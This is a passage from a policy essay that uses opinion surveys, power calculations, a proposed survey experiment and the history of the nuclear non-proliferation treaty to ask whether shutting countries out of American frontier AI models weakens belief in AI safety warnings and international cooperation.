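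People's general opinion of the United States explains a lot of the variation in whether they trust it to regulate AI. In Turkey, 57 per cent of people with a favourable view of the United States trusted it to do so, compared with 12 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. In Australia, the figures were 53 per cent on the political right and 15 per cent on the left. Most respondents were probably giving Pew their general opinion of America when they answered the question about AI.

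More importantly for premise 3, which says that seeing exclusion as self-interest lowers trust in safety arguments, Pew's question is about trust in the United States, not the danger of AI. A Brazilian who thinks AI is extremely dangerous and the U.S. government too lax would answer that she has no trust in the United States, even though she fully accepts the safety argument.

There are probably many people like her. Among Brazilians who were mainly excited about AI, 58 per cent trusted the United States to regulate it, compared with 30 per cent of those who were mainly concerned. Poushter and colleagues found the same pattern in 19 countries. So people who distrust the United States on AI tend to be more worried about AI, which is the opposite of what one would expect if distrust made people dismiss the danger. This is only a correlation, and distrust could still make some people less worried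 than they would otherwise be.

Lundgren and Tallberg found a similar result for companies. People who saw AI as a high risk were more likely to say that it needs regulation, but neither trust in technology firms nor trust in government made a significant difference. Two effects may be cancelling out, because distrust of a company is a reason both to want it regulated and to doubt what it says about the risks.

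Pew's figures on awareness bear on premise 1, that people abroad notice the exclusion. In Kenya, 49 per cent of adults had heard nothing at all about AI, as had 43 per cent in Indonesia, so they can hardly have a view on Anthropic's country list. Across the 25 countries, the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI correlated strongly with income per person (0.81). Most of the eleven countries that only Anthropic leaves out are very poor, so awareness is probably low there too.

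### How much the wording matters

Ipsos and Pew both asked Americans in late March 2025 whether they trusted their own authorities to regulate AI. Pew found that 44 per cent did, and Ipsos found 31 per cent. The two surveys differ more elsewhere, and neither is consistently higher. Pew found 70 per cent in Germany, where Ipsos found 49, and 33 per cent in Argentina, where Ipsos found 61.

Some of the gap between the Pew and Ipsos results comes from wording, since Pew asked about the respondent's country regulating "effectively" and Ipsos about the government regulating "responsibly". Some comes from sampling, since Pew interviewed Argentines face to face, whereas Ipsos works mostly online and so reaches people who are more urban and better educated. Because two competent pollsters can differ by over 20 points on nearly the same question in the same spring, comparing one pollster's figure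 for a served country with another's for an excluded one is not sound evidence of an effect of geofencing.

The Melbourne and KPMG study instead measures willingness to trust AI systems. More than half of people were unwilling, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. The New Times, a Rwandan newspaper, adds that 70 per cent thought regulation was needed. People who don't trust AI systems may be the most receptive audience for safety warnings, although journalists sometimes treat distrust of AI as bad news for AI policy in general.

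### China, the one excluded country

Lundgren and Tallberg asked people how far they agreed that AI requires regulation, on a scale from 1 to 7. China's average was 5.59, the highest of the seven countries, and the other six averaged 5.23. This gap doesn't show that being shut out of American models makes people favor regulation more, because Chinese respondents also gave higher ratings to every proposal in the study. Lundgren and Tallberg attribute those higher ratings to differences in how people use rating scales.

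Their experiment avoids this problem by making people choose between proposals. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers assigned these features at random, so they could measure how much each one affected the choice. Across the seven countries, aiming at safety instead of innovation made a proposal about 12 percentage points more likely to be chosen. The other two features had effects about a quarter as large.

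Chinese respondents also leaned slightly towards safety, but the result fell just short of statistical significance. They preferred national to international regulation, whereas people in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules. Americans had no clear preference for international rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in the two leading AI powers see less to gain from sharing authority, which would explain both results. Resentment at exclusion could also explain the Chinese preference, but not the American result, since nobody excludes Americans.

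Other evidence on Chinese opinion is thinner. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation, published a survey of students at elite Chinese universities. The students ranked misaligned AI as the least likely of several causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, pandemics and climate change, but about 61 per cent thought that AI would not be developed safely without cooperation between China and the United States. The survey is a useful example of people wanting cooperation without being very afraid of AI, though the students do not represent the Chinese public and the survey is at least two years old.

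According to Ipsos data reported in Asterisk, more than 85 per cent of Chinese respondents see AI as more beneficial than harmful, compared with less than 45 per cent of Americans. The magazine cautions that optimism and fear can look the same from outside among people who lived through the mass layoffs of the 1990s. Someone who expects AI to take the jobs of those who fall behind may be very enthusiastic about learning to use it. Respondents in an authoritarian state may also give answers that match official policy.

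People excluded from American models can still use AI from elsewhere. In the Melbourne study, more than 80 per cent of Chinese employees said they regularly used AI at work, compared with 58 per cent worldwide. Most of them presumably use Chinese models. China is therefore a bad test of what happens to people who lose access and have nothing to replace it.

Jungherr and colleagues expected people who saw AI as risky to oppose its military use. They found the reverse across the nine countries they surveyed, and suggest that some people see military AI as a strategic necessity because it is dangerous. Beijing's reaction to Mythos followed the same reasoning.

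### Why the comparison can't show cause

Suppose a pollster surveyed Russia, Iran and Ethiopia and found that people there took American safety warnings less seriously than people in served countries did. Exclusion might be the reason, but so might differences in income, in what the media report about the United States, or in which other models people can use.

Politics is the hardest of these differences to adjust for, because it affects both whether a country is served and whether its people trust American statements. American companies exclude Russia and Iran largely because of their hostile relations with Washington, and those relations would make Russians and Iranians distrust American statements even if Claude were available there. Researchers can adjust for income, but they have no served country with a history like Iran's with the United States to use as a comparison.

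Anthropic's longer list allows a somewhat better comparison. Ethiopians may use ChatGPT but not Claude, while Kenyans may use both. A pollster could ask people in each country how much they believe safety warnings from OpenAI and from Anthropic. If Ethiopians believed Anthropic less than OpenAI, and Kenyans believed both equally, general hostility to America could not explain the difference, since both companies are American. However, few people in either country may have heard of Anthropic, which would weaken the comparison.

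### June 2026 as a natural experiment

A sudden change in policy sometimes works like an experiment. Researchers measure how much opinion changed in a group the policy affected, then subtract the change in a similar group it didn't affect. This difference-in-differences estimate removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally.

The order of 12 June barred only foreigners from Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so Americans could have served as a comparison group if Anthropic had not switched both models off for everyone. Fable 5 had also been out for just three days and was back within three weeks, so most people had little time to notice its absence.

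But the reasons differed. Americans lost the models as a side effect, while Canadians lost them because the order targeted them by nationality. A difference-in-differences estimate would therefore measure how people reacted to being singled out, separately from the inconvenience of losing access. That reaction is arguably closer to premise 3 than the loss of access is. People in countries that Anthropic already excluded would make a third group, since the order targeted them too but didn't take away any access they had.

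Such a study needs the same questions from before and after the ban, and no pollster seems to have them. It would also need many more people than pollsters usually interview. With 1,000 respondents in each of the four groups (foreigners and Americans, before and after) and answers near 50 per cent, the calculation is:

- sampling variance in each group: 0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000 = 0.00025
- standard error of the estimate: √(4 × 0.00025) = 0.032
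- margin of error at 95 per cent confidence: 1.96 × 0.032 = 0.062, or about 6 percentage points

If the ban had really lowered foreigners' belief in safety warnings by 5 points, this study would probably have missed it. It would have about a one in three chance of a statistically significant result. To have a four in five chance, it would need the following samples:

| True effect | People needed in each of the four groups |
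|---|---|
| 10 points | about 800 |
| 5 points | about 3,100 |
| 3 points | about 8,700 |
| 2 points | about 19,600 |

Interviewing the same people twice would reduce the margin of error, though it is too late to do that for June. Each person's second answer tends to resemble the first, so if the two answers had a correlation of 0.6, the margin for groups of 1,000 would fall from 6 points to about 4.

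Real samples are usually worse than these figures imply. Lundgren and Tallberg's panel underrepresented less educated people in India, so the pollster gave those it reached weights of up to 17 times the average. By a standard approximation, weights that uneven make 2,060 Indian respondents about as informative as 300 people chosen at random. With four groups of that quality, the margin would be 11 points, so a report that opinion "did not change" after June would mean very little.

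### Experiments on fair rules

Researchers can also create the differences they want to study instead of waiting for an event to produce them. Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve did this for climate policy in *Mass Support for Global Climate Agreements Depends on Institutional Design* (2013), using the same kind of randomised proposals as Lundgren and Tallberg. People in France, Germany, Britain and the United States compared hypothetical climate agreements. They were more likely to support one if it cost less, shared the costs by a familiar principle of fairness, included more countries and imposed a small penalty on countries that missed their targets. Changes of this kind could raise American support from 29 to 47 per cent.

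This is good evidence that the public cares how a global agreement treats different countries. It is weaker evidence that people care about fairness itself, since an agreement that includes more countries is also more likely to work. Bechtel and Scheve tested support for a policy and did not ask whether an unfair treaty made anyone doubt that the climate was warming. An unfair AI regime could similarly lose support even if people still believed AI was dangerous. The survey results therefore bear more on premise 4, which concerns cooperation, than on premise 3.

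Dellmuth and Tallberg ran experiments with almost 10,000 people in Germany, Britain and the United States to test how people form opinions of international organisations. Some respondents read praise or criticism of bodies such as the United Nations and the International Monetary Fund. Comments from governments and civil society groups changed opinions more than the organisations' own statements did, and criticism had more effect than praise.

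If the same holds for AI companies, a complaint from President Lula could do more damage than the restriction itself, and Anthropic's explanation might do little to repair it. That is a guess, because respondents may see a company quite differently from the United Nations.

### An experiment on the third premise

Premise 3 needs a randomised test. Researchers could run it in Brazil, Indonesia and Kenya, where people can use the American models but have no frontier developer of their own.

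Before giving any information, the interviewer would ask whether respondents had heard of AI models that some countries can't use, and why they thought those countries were excluded. The answers would show how many people had noticed the exclusion and what motive they saw in it, which covers premises 1 and 2.

Each respondent would then read one of three short, accurate passages, chosen at random:

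- a description of what Claude Mythos 5 can do, with nothing about access
- the same description, plus the June order that barred foreigners from using it
- the same description, plus an account of how Anthropic withheld the earlier Mythos Preview from nearly everyone, including most Americans

All respondents would next read the same warning that advanced AI could help attackers disable power grids. Half would see it attributed to Anthropic and half to a scientist at a university in their own country. To avoid deceiving respondents, the researchers would need a warning that both sources had given.

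Respondents would then say how likely they thought serious harm was, and whether their government should accept limits that applied to every country. If those who had read about the June order gave lower ratings than those who had read nothing about access, premise 3 would have its first direct support. Comparing them with the third group would show whether people object to any restriction or only to restriction aimed at foreigners. The researchers should report opinions of Anthropic and the United States separately.

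If the June order made people doubt Anthropic but not the local scientist, safety advocates could avoid most of the damage by having someone other than Anthropic give the warning.

Inattention would weaken the results. Only about 61 per cent of Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents passed a test of whether they had read a question properly, and in India fewer than half did. If four in ten people skipped the passage, a 5-point effect on those who read it would shrink to 3 points overall. Three passages and two speakers make six groups. With 1,600 people in each, the margin of error would be about 2.5 points for comparing two passages and about 5 points for testing whether the speaker changes the effect. This would require 9,600 people per country, or 28,800 across three countries, slightly more than Pew interviewed outside the United States.

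Reading one paragraph in a survey also can't reproduce years of closed accounts and hostile headlines, so the real effect could be larger. It could equally be smaller, since people forget what they read in surveys. Interviewing them again a few weeks later would show how much of the effect had lasted.

We also could not infer from the public's answers how a ministry would respond. In Lundgren and Tallberg's data, people with high incomes, degrees and professional jobs favored safety over innovation less than everyone else did, and most officials belong to that group. Researchers could give officials the same passages, but they probably could not recruit more than 300. With 150 officials reading each of two passages, the margin of error for the difference between the groups would be about 11 percentage points.

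## Unequal rules in the nuclear non-proliferation regime

Nobody has run that experiment on officials, but governments have lived under an openly unequal safety regime since 1970, when the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) came into force. The treaty lets five members keep nuclear weapons, and all the others have promised not to acquire them. Many of the others have called this unfair from the start. Their response is some of the best historical evidence on premise 4, that lost trust reduces cooperation. It also bears on premise 3, because it shows whether resentment made them doubt the danger.

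### Who promised what

The NPT is the best-known access bargain. Its five privileged members are the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. The treaty defines a "nuclear-weapon state" as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, so no other country can ever become one, regardless of its conduct.

| Promise | Who makes it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Not to help others get nuclear weapons (Article I) | The five | No inspectors |
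| Not to acquire nuclear weapons (Article II) | Everyone else | International inspectors, under Article III |
| To share peaceful nuclear technology as fully as possible (Article IV) | All members able to do so | No inspectors |
| To negotiate in good faith towards disarmament (Article VI) | All members, though mainly the five in practice | Other members, at a conference every five years or so |

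Governments tell the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) what nuclear material they have and where, and its inspectors measure, sample, seal and film the material to check that none has gone missing. The five recognized nuclear-weapon states don't have to accept inspections, though they have volunteered some of their civilian sites. Article VI of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sets no date for disarmament.

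Article IV describes peaceful use as an "inalienable right" that members hold "without discrimination". Most members read this right as covering both power stations and the plants that make fuel for them. The fuel plants cause most of the problems, because a plant that enriches uranium to about 5 per cent for a power station can also enrich it to about 90 per cent for a bomb.

For many members, reactors were probably a smaller part of the bargain than assurance about their neighbours. A country that gives up the bomb also gets its neighbours' promises to do the same, backed by inspections. *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, lists reduced uncertainty about what other states are doing among the main reasons for optimism about the treaty.

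### Supplier controls and the Indian exception

India never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In May 1974 it exploded a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries met in London in response and agreed on common conditions for nuclear sales, which they published in 1978. They became known as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which now has 48 members. In 1992 the group decided that a buyer must open all its nuclear facilities to inspection, not only the one that would use the purchase.

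The group isn't part of the treaty, and its customers had no vote on its rules. A developing country could sign the NPT, accept inspections, and then find that exporters had added conditions to the trade it thought it had been promised. In Scharpf's terms, the rules had no input legitimacy among the countries they bound. The American chip rule of November 2026 had much the same problem in Malaysia.

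In September 2008, after three years of American lobbying, the group exempted India from the 1992 condition. India agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under inspection and repeated its promise not to test nuclear weapons again. Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the last members to drop their objections. India could now buy reactors and fuel abroad while keeping its weapons, whereas NPT members had given up weapons to get the same trade.

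Supporters of the exception had a reasonable case, since more Indian reactors came under inspection and India had not been selling weapons technology to others. But it was widely known that Washington also wanted India as a partner against China. Buchanan and Keohane's criticism that the IMF was lenient with countries that had powerful patrons also applies here. China later went ahead with more reactors for Pakistan, another nuclear-armed country outside the treaty, without asking the group for a similar exemption.

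### The charge of discrimination

During the negotiations over the non-proliferation treaty in Geneva in 1967, the Indian delegate, V. C. Trivedi, said that countries with civilian nuclear programmes could tolerate apartheid in nuclear weapons, but not in their economic and peaceful development. He was objecting chiefly to a plan to stop countries like India from using nuclear explosives for purposes such as digging canals, a use that governments took seriously at the time. Many governments have since put up with others having a weapon they lack, but complained much more when someone restricted their use of a civilian technology.

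Jaswant Singh, an adviser to India's prime minister who soon became foreign minister, revived the word "apartheid" in *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (Foreign Affairs, 1998), published after India's second round of nuclear tests. He argued that the Non-Proliferation Treaty had permanently legitimized five countries' nuclear weapons, and that India could not be expected to accept a security arrangement that excluded it.

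The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of about 120 mostly developing countries, has made a more practical version of the complaint. Nearly all its members signed the NPT. They say they have honored the treaty while the five nuclear-weapon states have kept their weapons, that export controls hold back their development, and that any inspections beyond the original ones must remain voluntary. After 2008 they added that a country outside the treaty was getting benefits meant for members.

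India's leaders may well have been sincere when they objected to discrimination in 1967, but they also had a security motive. India had lost a border war to China in 1962, and China tested its first bomb two years later, so India had good reason to keep its nuclear options open even under a perfectly equal treaty. In 2016 India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which it had criticised for decades, and China has held up the application on the ground that India has not signed the NPT. India's attitude to the group softened considerably once the group began to accommodate India, which suggests that its leaders objected more to being excluded than to the group's existence.

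### What the resentment cost

The unequal rules have not greatly reduced the treaty's membership. More than 190 countries have joined, and according to CSIS, only North Korea has withdrawn. Some of the treaty's harshest critics eventually joined, including Brazil, which did so in 1998 after calling it discriminatory for 30 years.

The harm from these unequal rules was clearest later, when the nuclear-weapon states and their allies asked for stricter inspections. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq, an NPT member, had been running a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, under which a country gives inspectors more information and lets them visit places it has not declared. About 140 countries now have one in force. Most of the rest have few or no nuclear facilities, but the holdouts include Brazil, Argentina and Egypt.

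Brazil explained in its 2008 defence strategy that it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear-weapon states had made progress on their own disarmament. Egypt has pointed to Israel, which has nuclear weapons and has never joined the NPT. These statements are close to the evidence needed for premise 4, which is a government naming unequal treatment as its reason for refusing to cooperate. They aren't conclusive, because Brazil had other reasons too. Its navy was developing a nuclear-powered submarine and guarded the design of its enrichment machines, and a government in that position would dislike extra inspections under any treaty.

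Resistance to limits on making nuclear fuel has been stronger. In 2004 President George W. Bush proposed that suppliers refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing equipment to any country that didn't already have a working plant, which would have created a second permanent division between haves and have-nots. The Nuclear Suppliers Group debated the idea until 2011, when it settled on conditions that any country could in principle meet. The wording let Brazil and Argentina qualify through their joint inspection agency instead of the Additional Protocol.

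The United States also tried persuading countries one at a time not to make nuclear fuel. Cleary (2012), in *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making*, describes a resurgence of such proposals, including American plans for a "Gold Standard" cooperation agreement and several schemes to guarantee fuel to countries that don't make their own. The United Arab Emirates accepted the Gold Standard in 2009 and gave up enrichment and reprocessing. Its agreement included a clause letting it ask for new terms if the United States gave a neighbour a better deal. Apart from Taiwan, hardly any buyer has accepted the same legal commitment since. The Emirates' clause suggests that a government can accept a restriction as long as its neighbours are bound by it too.

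### Three failed conferences in a row

Members review the treaty roughly every five years and try to agree on a final document by consensus. The conferences of 1980 and 1990 failed largely over nuclear testing, a dispute about whether the five recognized nuclear-weapon states were keeping their promises. The most recent failures seem to have had different causes.

| Conference | Main sticking point | Who objected |
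|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A proposed conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction | The United States |
| 2022 | References to Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in Ukraine | Russia |
| 2026 | A sentence on Iran | Iran objected to it, and the United States insisted on it |

The 2026 conference ended in New York on 22 May after four weeks. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the eight-page final draft contained the words "Iran can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". American diplomats insisted on keeping the sentence. Iran rejected it and objected to the removal of an earlier passage condemning American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear sites. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, concluded that there was no consensus and did not put the draft forward.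 He called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime".

Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, says that the conference deadlocked over a single regional issue, as in 2015 and 2022, and that review conferences should not focus on regional issues. On that view, the failures are poor evidence of general resentment of unequal rules. Russia, which blocked agreement in 2022, is one of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes, so it has no grievance about being left out.

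That seems right for 2022 but a little too simple for the other two. Arab governments had agreed in 1995 to extend the treaty indefinitely in return for a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of nuclear weapons. By 2015 there was still no zone, and Israel still had its weapons. Iran's complaint in 2026 also concerned status, since two nuclear-armed states had attacked inspected facilities in a country without nuclear weapons. Iran is an awkward advocate for fair treatment, because the IAEA's board had found it in breach of its own inspection agreement. But a government elsewhere could dislike Iran's conduct and still wonder how much protection it would get from following the rules itself.

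Even so, diplomats from 130 countries attended, and the Arms Control Association reports that members stressed their general support for the treaty throughout. The treaty stays in force with or without a final document. Six months later, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, still found divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the treaty's bargain.

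### The ban treaty

The most organised protest against the NPT's inequality came in 2017, when 122 countries voted at the United Nations to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which bans the weapons for everybody. The nuclear-armed states and nearly all their allies stayed away from the negotiations. No nuclear-armed state has joined the treaty, but more than 70 other countries have. In *From Vienna to New York*, Asagiri (2026) looked ahead to the treaty's first review conference in late 2026.

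This may be the most useful episode in nuclear history for assessing premise 3. The governments behind the ban had a real grievance against the countries that lectured them about proliferation, yet they spent several years publicising what nuclear explosions do to people, then bound themselves a second time not to acquire the weapons. If resentment made people doubt a danger, these governments should have begun to say that the danger of nuclear weapons was exaggerated, or that they needed some of their own. They rejected the unequal limit because they took the danger seriously. The official in Brasília imagined earlier, who accepts that AI is dangerous and concludes that Washington should not decide who gets it, would be reasoning as they did.

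The nuclear comparison applies only partly to AI. Nobody had to take Washington's word that nuclear weapons were dangerous, because Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown it and other countries could measure the fallout from later tests. Warnings about future AI models don't yet have comparable evidence behind them, so distrust can weaken them more.

### Does the treaty work?

Nearly every country has joined the NPT, but that would matter little if the treaty did nothing to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Only ten countries have ever built them, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s, though the treaty may not be the reason.

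CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* reports that of 13 earlier statistical studies, six found less proliferation among treaty members and seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. The treaty's effect is hard to measure mainly because countries choose whether to join, and the data don't distinguish between different kinds of members. Some never wanted nuclear weapons and lost nothing by signing. Others wanted them, signed under pressure, and then found that inspections made a weapons programme too hard to hide. Still others signed under one government and regretted it under the next.

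Comparing members with non-members can be very misleading, as an invented example shows. Suppose the treaty has no effect. Of 100 countries, 80 have no interest in the bomb, and all 80 join. The other 20 are interested, and half of them join. Each of the 20 has a 30 per cent chance of pursuing a weapon, whether it joins or not. On average, 3 of the 90 members and 3 of the 10 non-members will then pursue one. The rate is 3.3 per cent inside the treaty and 30 per cent outside, so the treaty appears to cut the risk ninefold, although the gap comes entirely from which countries joined.

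Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to deal with this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016) by estimating how likely each country was to ratify the NPT, given its circumstances, and comparing members with non-members that had looked about equally likely to join. They estimated that the probability of a country pursuing nuclear weapons in any one year was 6.65 per cent outside the treaty and 1.14 per cent inside it.

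Matching only removes differences that researchers can observe, and a government that secretly wants the bomb has reason to hide it. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result. CSIS considers their analysis the most credible statistical answer so far but thinks the causal question may be impossible to settle, because nobody can assign countries to a treaty at random. An unequal treaty probably did restrain some of its members, though nobody knows very precisely by how much.

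### Does it matter how the nuclear-weapon states behave?

Critics of the NPT often say that the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes would get more cooperation from other countries if they disarmed faster. The equivalent argument for AI is that other countries would be more willing to accept limits if American companies faced them at home.

Jeffrey Knopf's *Nuclear Disarmament and Nonproliferation* (2012/13) analyzes arguments and cases, rather than statistics, to distinguish the ways disarmament might influence other governments, such as by strengthening a norm, showing good faith under Article VI, or changing their security calculations. Some of these could encourage proliferation, since an ally that relies on American nuclear weapons for protection may want its own if the United States gives them up. Knopf concluded that disarmament probably helps, but modestly, and more with some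 countries than with others.

Matthew Kroenig was more sceptical. In *US Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2016), he found no statistical relationship between the size of the American arsenal and whether other countries explored, pursued or acquired nuclear weapons, whether suppliers gave sensitive nuclear help to non-nuclear states, or how governments voted on proliferation in the UN Security Council.

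Kroenig's result is less decisive than it sounds. The size of the US arsenal is the same for every country in a given year, so his thousands of country-years contain only a few dozen different values. The arsenal also shrank fairly steadily after peaking at about 31,000 warheads in 1967, which makes its effect hard to separate from the many other changes over those decades. And foreign diplomats may judge Washington's sincerity more by a test ban or a broken promise than by the number of warheads.

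Neither study measured whether countries accept tougher inspections, which Brazil refused to do. Their findings are compatible with Brazil's refusal if self-restraint by the leading powers has little effect on whether a country wants the bomb but some effect on what extra burdens it will accept. Self-restraint may therefore win a government credibility without changing what others do for their own security.

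### Does sharing civilian technology spread weapons?

An access bargain gives countries technology in exchange for restraint. If that technology helps them build weapons, it undermines the purpose of the bargain.

*Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. It found that countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to succeed at it, especially if they also faced a security threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor, which most people think harmless, raised the risk. Fuhrmann wrote that "proliferation-proof" assistance does not exist.

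Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied help from the IAEA, the most obvious reward that the treaty's members receive for forgoing nuclear weapons. Using data on the agency's technical cooperation projects since 1972, they found that countries with projects related to the nuclear fuel cycle were significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons. The fuel cycle includes enriching uranium and recovering plutonium from spent fuel.

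Like research on the treaty, both studies have trouble separating cause from effect. A government that already wants a bomb has good reason to sign cooperation agreements and ask the IAEA for help with fuel, so the help may be a result of its ambitions as well as a cause.

Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), looked instead at countries that were producing nuclear electricity or building reactors to do so, and found that they were not significantly more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons. Among countries with a weapons programme, those with nuclear energy were not significantly more likely to succeed.

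Miller accepts that reactors make a bomb technically easier to build, because they train engineers and produce plutonium. He argues that they also create two political obstacles. A country with a nuclear energy programme buys equipment from foreign firms, runs large visible sites and usually accepts inspections, so others are more likely to detect a secret weapons effort. It also depends on foreign supplies, so sanctions hurt it more. These obstacles exist largely because policymakers worried that energy programmes would lead to weapons and tried to weaken the link. Hymans (2011) goes further, arguing that civilian cooperation may often "subtly but seriously hamper" a developing country's ability to build weapons.

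The findings conflict less than they appear to, because an agreement to share technology is different from a working power programme. A country can sign many agreements, learn what it needs and never build a power station that depends on imported fuel. The proliferation risk seems to depend on whether the supplier can still see and influence what happens after the sale.

That favours hosted AI models over downloaded ones, because the developer keeps some of the visibility and leverage that Miller describes. A developer that turns foreign users away gives up both. But the comparison is limited, because an inspector can spend months working out whether a country is diverting plutonium, while someone who gets one useful answer about a software flaw can do harm within hours.

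### Did they join because they believed, or because Washington pushed?

In *The Hegemon's Tool Kit* (2022), Rebecca Davis Gibbons argues that the United States built the regime's near-universal membership through persistent effort, starting with diplomacy, then using rewards and pressure where diplomacy failed. Countries more deeply embedded in the American-led order joined sooner and needed less persuading. If she is right, the regime's wide membership is weaker evidence that countries found its unequal rules acceptable.

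In the mid-1970s South Korea, which depended on American troops, cancelled its purchase of a French plant for recovering plutonium after the United States objected. Around the same time West Germany agreed to sell Brazil a complete nuclear fuel cycle, and the United States failed to stop the deal. Cuba did not join the NPT until 2002.

However, many of the countries with close ties to Washington that joined early also had American protection, so they had less need for a bomb. The Soviet Union pushed its own allies to sign as well. The Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank, says that cooperation between the superpowers drove nuclear security for decades but has faltered in recent years.

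Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts more weight on belief. He argues that governments signed treaties like the NPT, and accepted inspections they might otherwise have found expensive or intrusive, because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable risk. President John F. Kennedy reportedly put the chance of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher. Finke assumes that governments willing to negotiate limits on AI would feel similarly about AI, which is a large assumption for countries that have not entered negotiations.

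Belief and pressure probably both contributed to support for the NPT. Fear of nuclear war explains why the superpowers wanted the treaty and why few governments disputed its aim. Pressure helps explain why so many accepted the lesser position it gave them. In Hurd's terms, much of the cooperation probably began as coercion or self-interest, and some of it may later have become habit. The NPT therefore shows that unequal rules can last for half a century when two superpowers back them, but not how long they would last on their merits alone.

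AI has no equivalent of the backing that the two superpowers gave the NPT. They both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, whereas the United States and China are rivals over models and chips. Washington has used its influence to sell American AI and keep it from China, but it has not asked Indonesia or Brazil to sign anything like the NPT.

### Where the comparison with AI holds, and where it breaks

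Nuclear technology and frontier AI have some close similarities. In each case, a few countries developed the technology first and then warned others about the dangers of following. Both technologies have civilian and military uses, and both need equipment that few companies can make. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, points out that AI hardware production is more concentrated. Each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making advanced AI chips depend on one to three companies. He bases his proposal for a chip treaty on this concentration, but warns that the proposal would be much less attractive if developers learned to train frontier models with less computing power or with chips spread over many sites.

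Concentration of supply also affects legitimacy. Nuclear suppliers had to coordinate through a group, and in 2008 even the United States had to win over Austria and New Zealand. It could issue its chip rule of November 2026 on its own, which makes the rule quicker to write and harder for anyone abroad to influence.

The largest difference is that people outside the United States have no treaty right to a frontier model. When a supplier refuses to sell a reactor to an NPT member, that member can cite Article IV and complain at a conference. An Ethiopian developer whom Anthropic turns away has no such text to cite. Exclusion from AI could be less damaging because it breaks no promise, but the excluded have made no promises either. An NPT member gives up the bomb in exchange for technology and inspections of its neighbours, while a country missing from Anthropic's list gets no assurance about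 anyone else's conduct.

The NPT also requires a country that wants to leave to give three months' notice and explain what extraordinary events have forced it to go. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal as legitimate. By contrast, Lutnick's letter of 12 June 2026 took Claude Fable 5 away from the citizens of every American ally on the day the letter arrived.

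Nuclear and AI restrictions also differ in who decides them. Nuclear exporters are often private companies, but they need a government licence for each sale, and a government is accountable for any refusal. With AI models, the companies wrote the country lists, and the government stepped in only later and irregularly. A diplomat contesting Ethiopia's absence from Claude's list would have to approach Anthropic, a San Francisco company that no treaty binds. But a company can correct a bad restriction in a week, whereas the Nuclear Suppliers Group took seven years to agree its rules on enrichment.

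A more practical problem with the nuclear comparison is that AI models can be copied. Nuclear inspection depends on counting material. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb, and a country that hands over 8 kilograms no longer has it. Copying a model's weights leaves the original in place, so an inspector would find nothing missing. Inspectors could instead count chips and data centres to learn who can train or run a large model, but this wouldn't show how many people have downloaded one. Chemical and biological controls have had a similar problem, because the materials are common and living ones multiply.

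Finally, the NPT depends on a distinction between using nuclear technology and possessing a nuclear weapon. The distinction is blurred at enrichment plants but fairly clear elsewhere. A hospital, for example, can treat cancer with radioactive material without getting any closer to building a bomb. This distinction allowed members to accept inequality in weapons while demanding equality in the use of the technology. Frontier models have no comparable dividing line. The same ability that lets Claude Mythos 5 find a flaw in a bank's software for the bank to repair would also let a thief exploit it.

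Companies can still separate legitimate use from misuse to some degree, with filters and checks on who is asking, and Fable 5 was an attempt to do so. Country lists block a schoolteacher in Tehran who wants to plan lessons along with a military hacker who might misuse the model, so they impose the kind of inequality that Trivedi said countries would not tolerate. But people in most countries can open an account, and their governments complain about chips, early access and the risk of being cut off suddenly.

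If nuclear history is any guide, those governments are more likely to resist inspections than to deny that AI is dangerous or stay away from meetings. Brazil joined the treaty but later refused the extra inspections that would have made it work better, citing promises that others had not kept. Similarly, a government might sign a general declaration on AI safety and then resist requests to inspect its data centres.

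## Virus samples and chemical and biological export controls

When Brazil refused extra nuclear inspections, other countries lost some reassurance but nothing they needed to protect their own people. Indonesia had more leverage in 2007 because it was the country worst hit by a dangerous strain of bird flu, and foreign scientists needed samples from Indonesian patients to track the virus properly.

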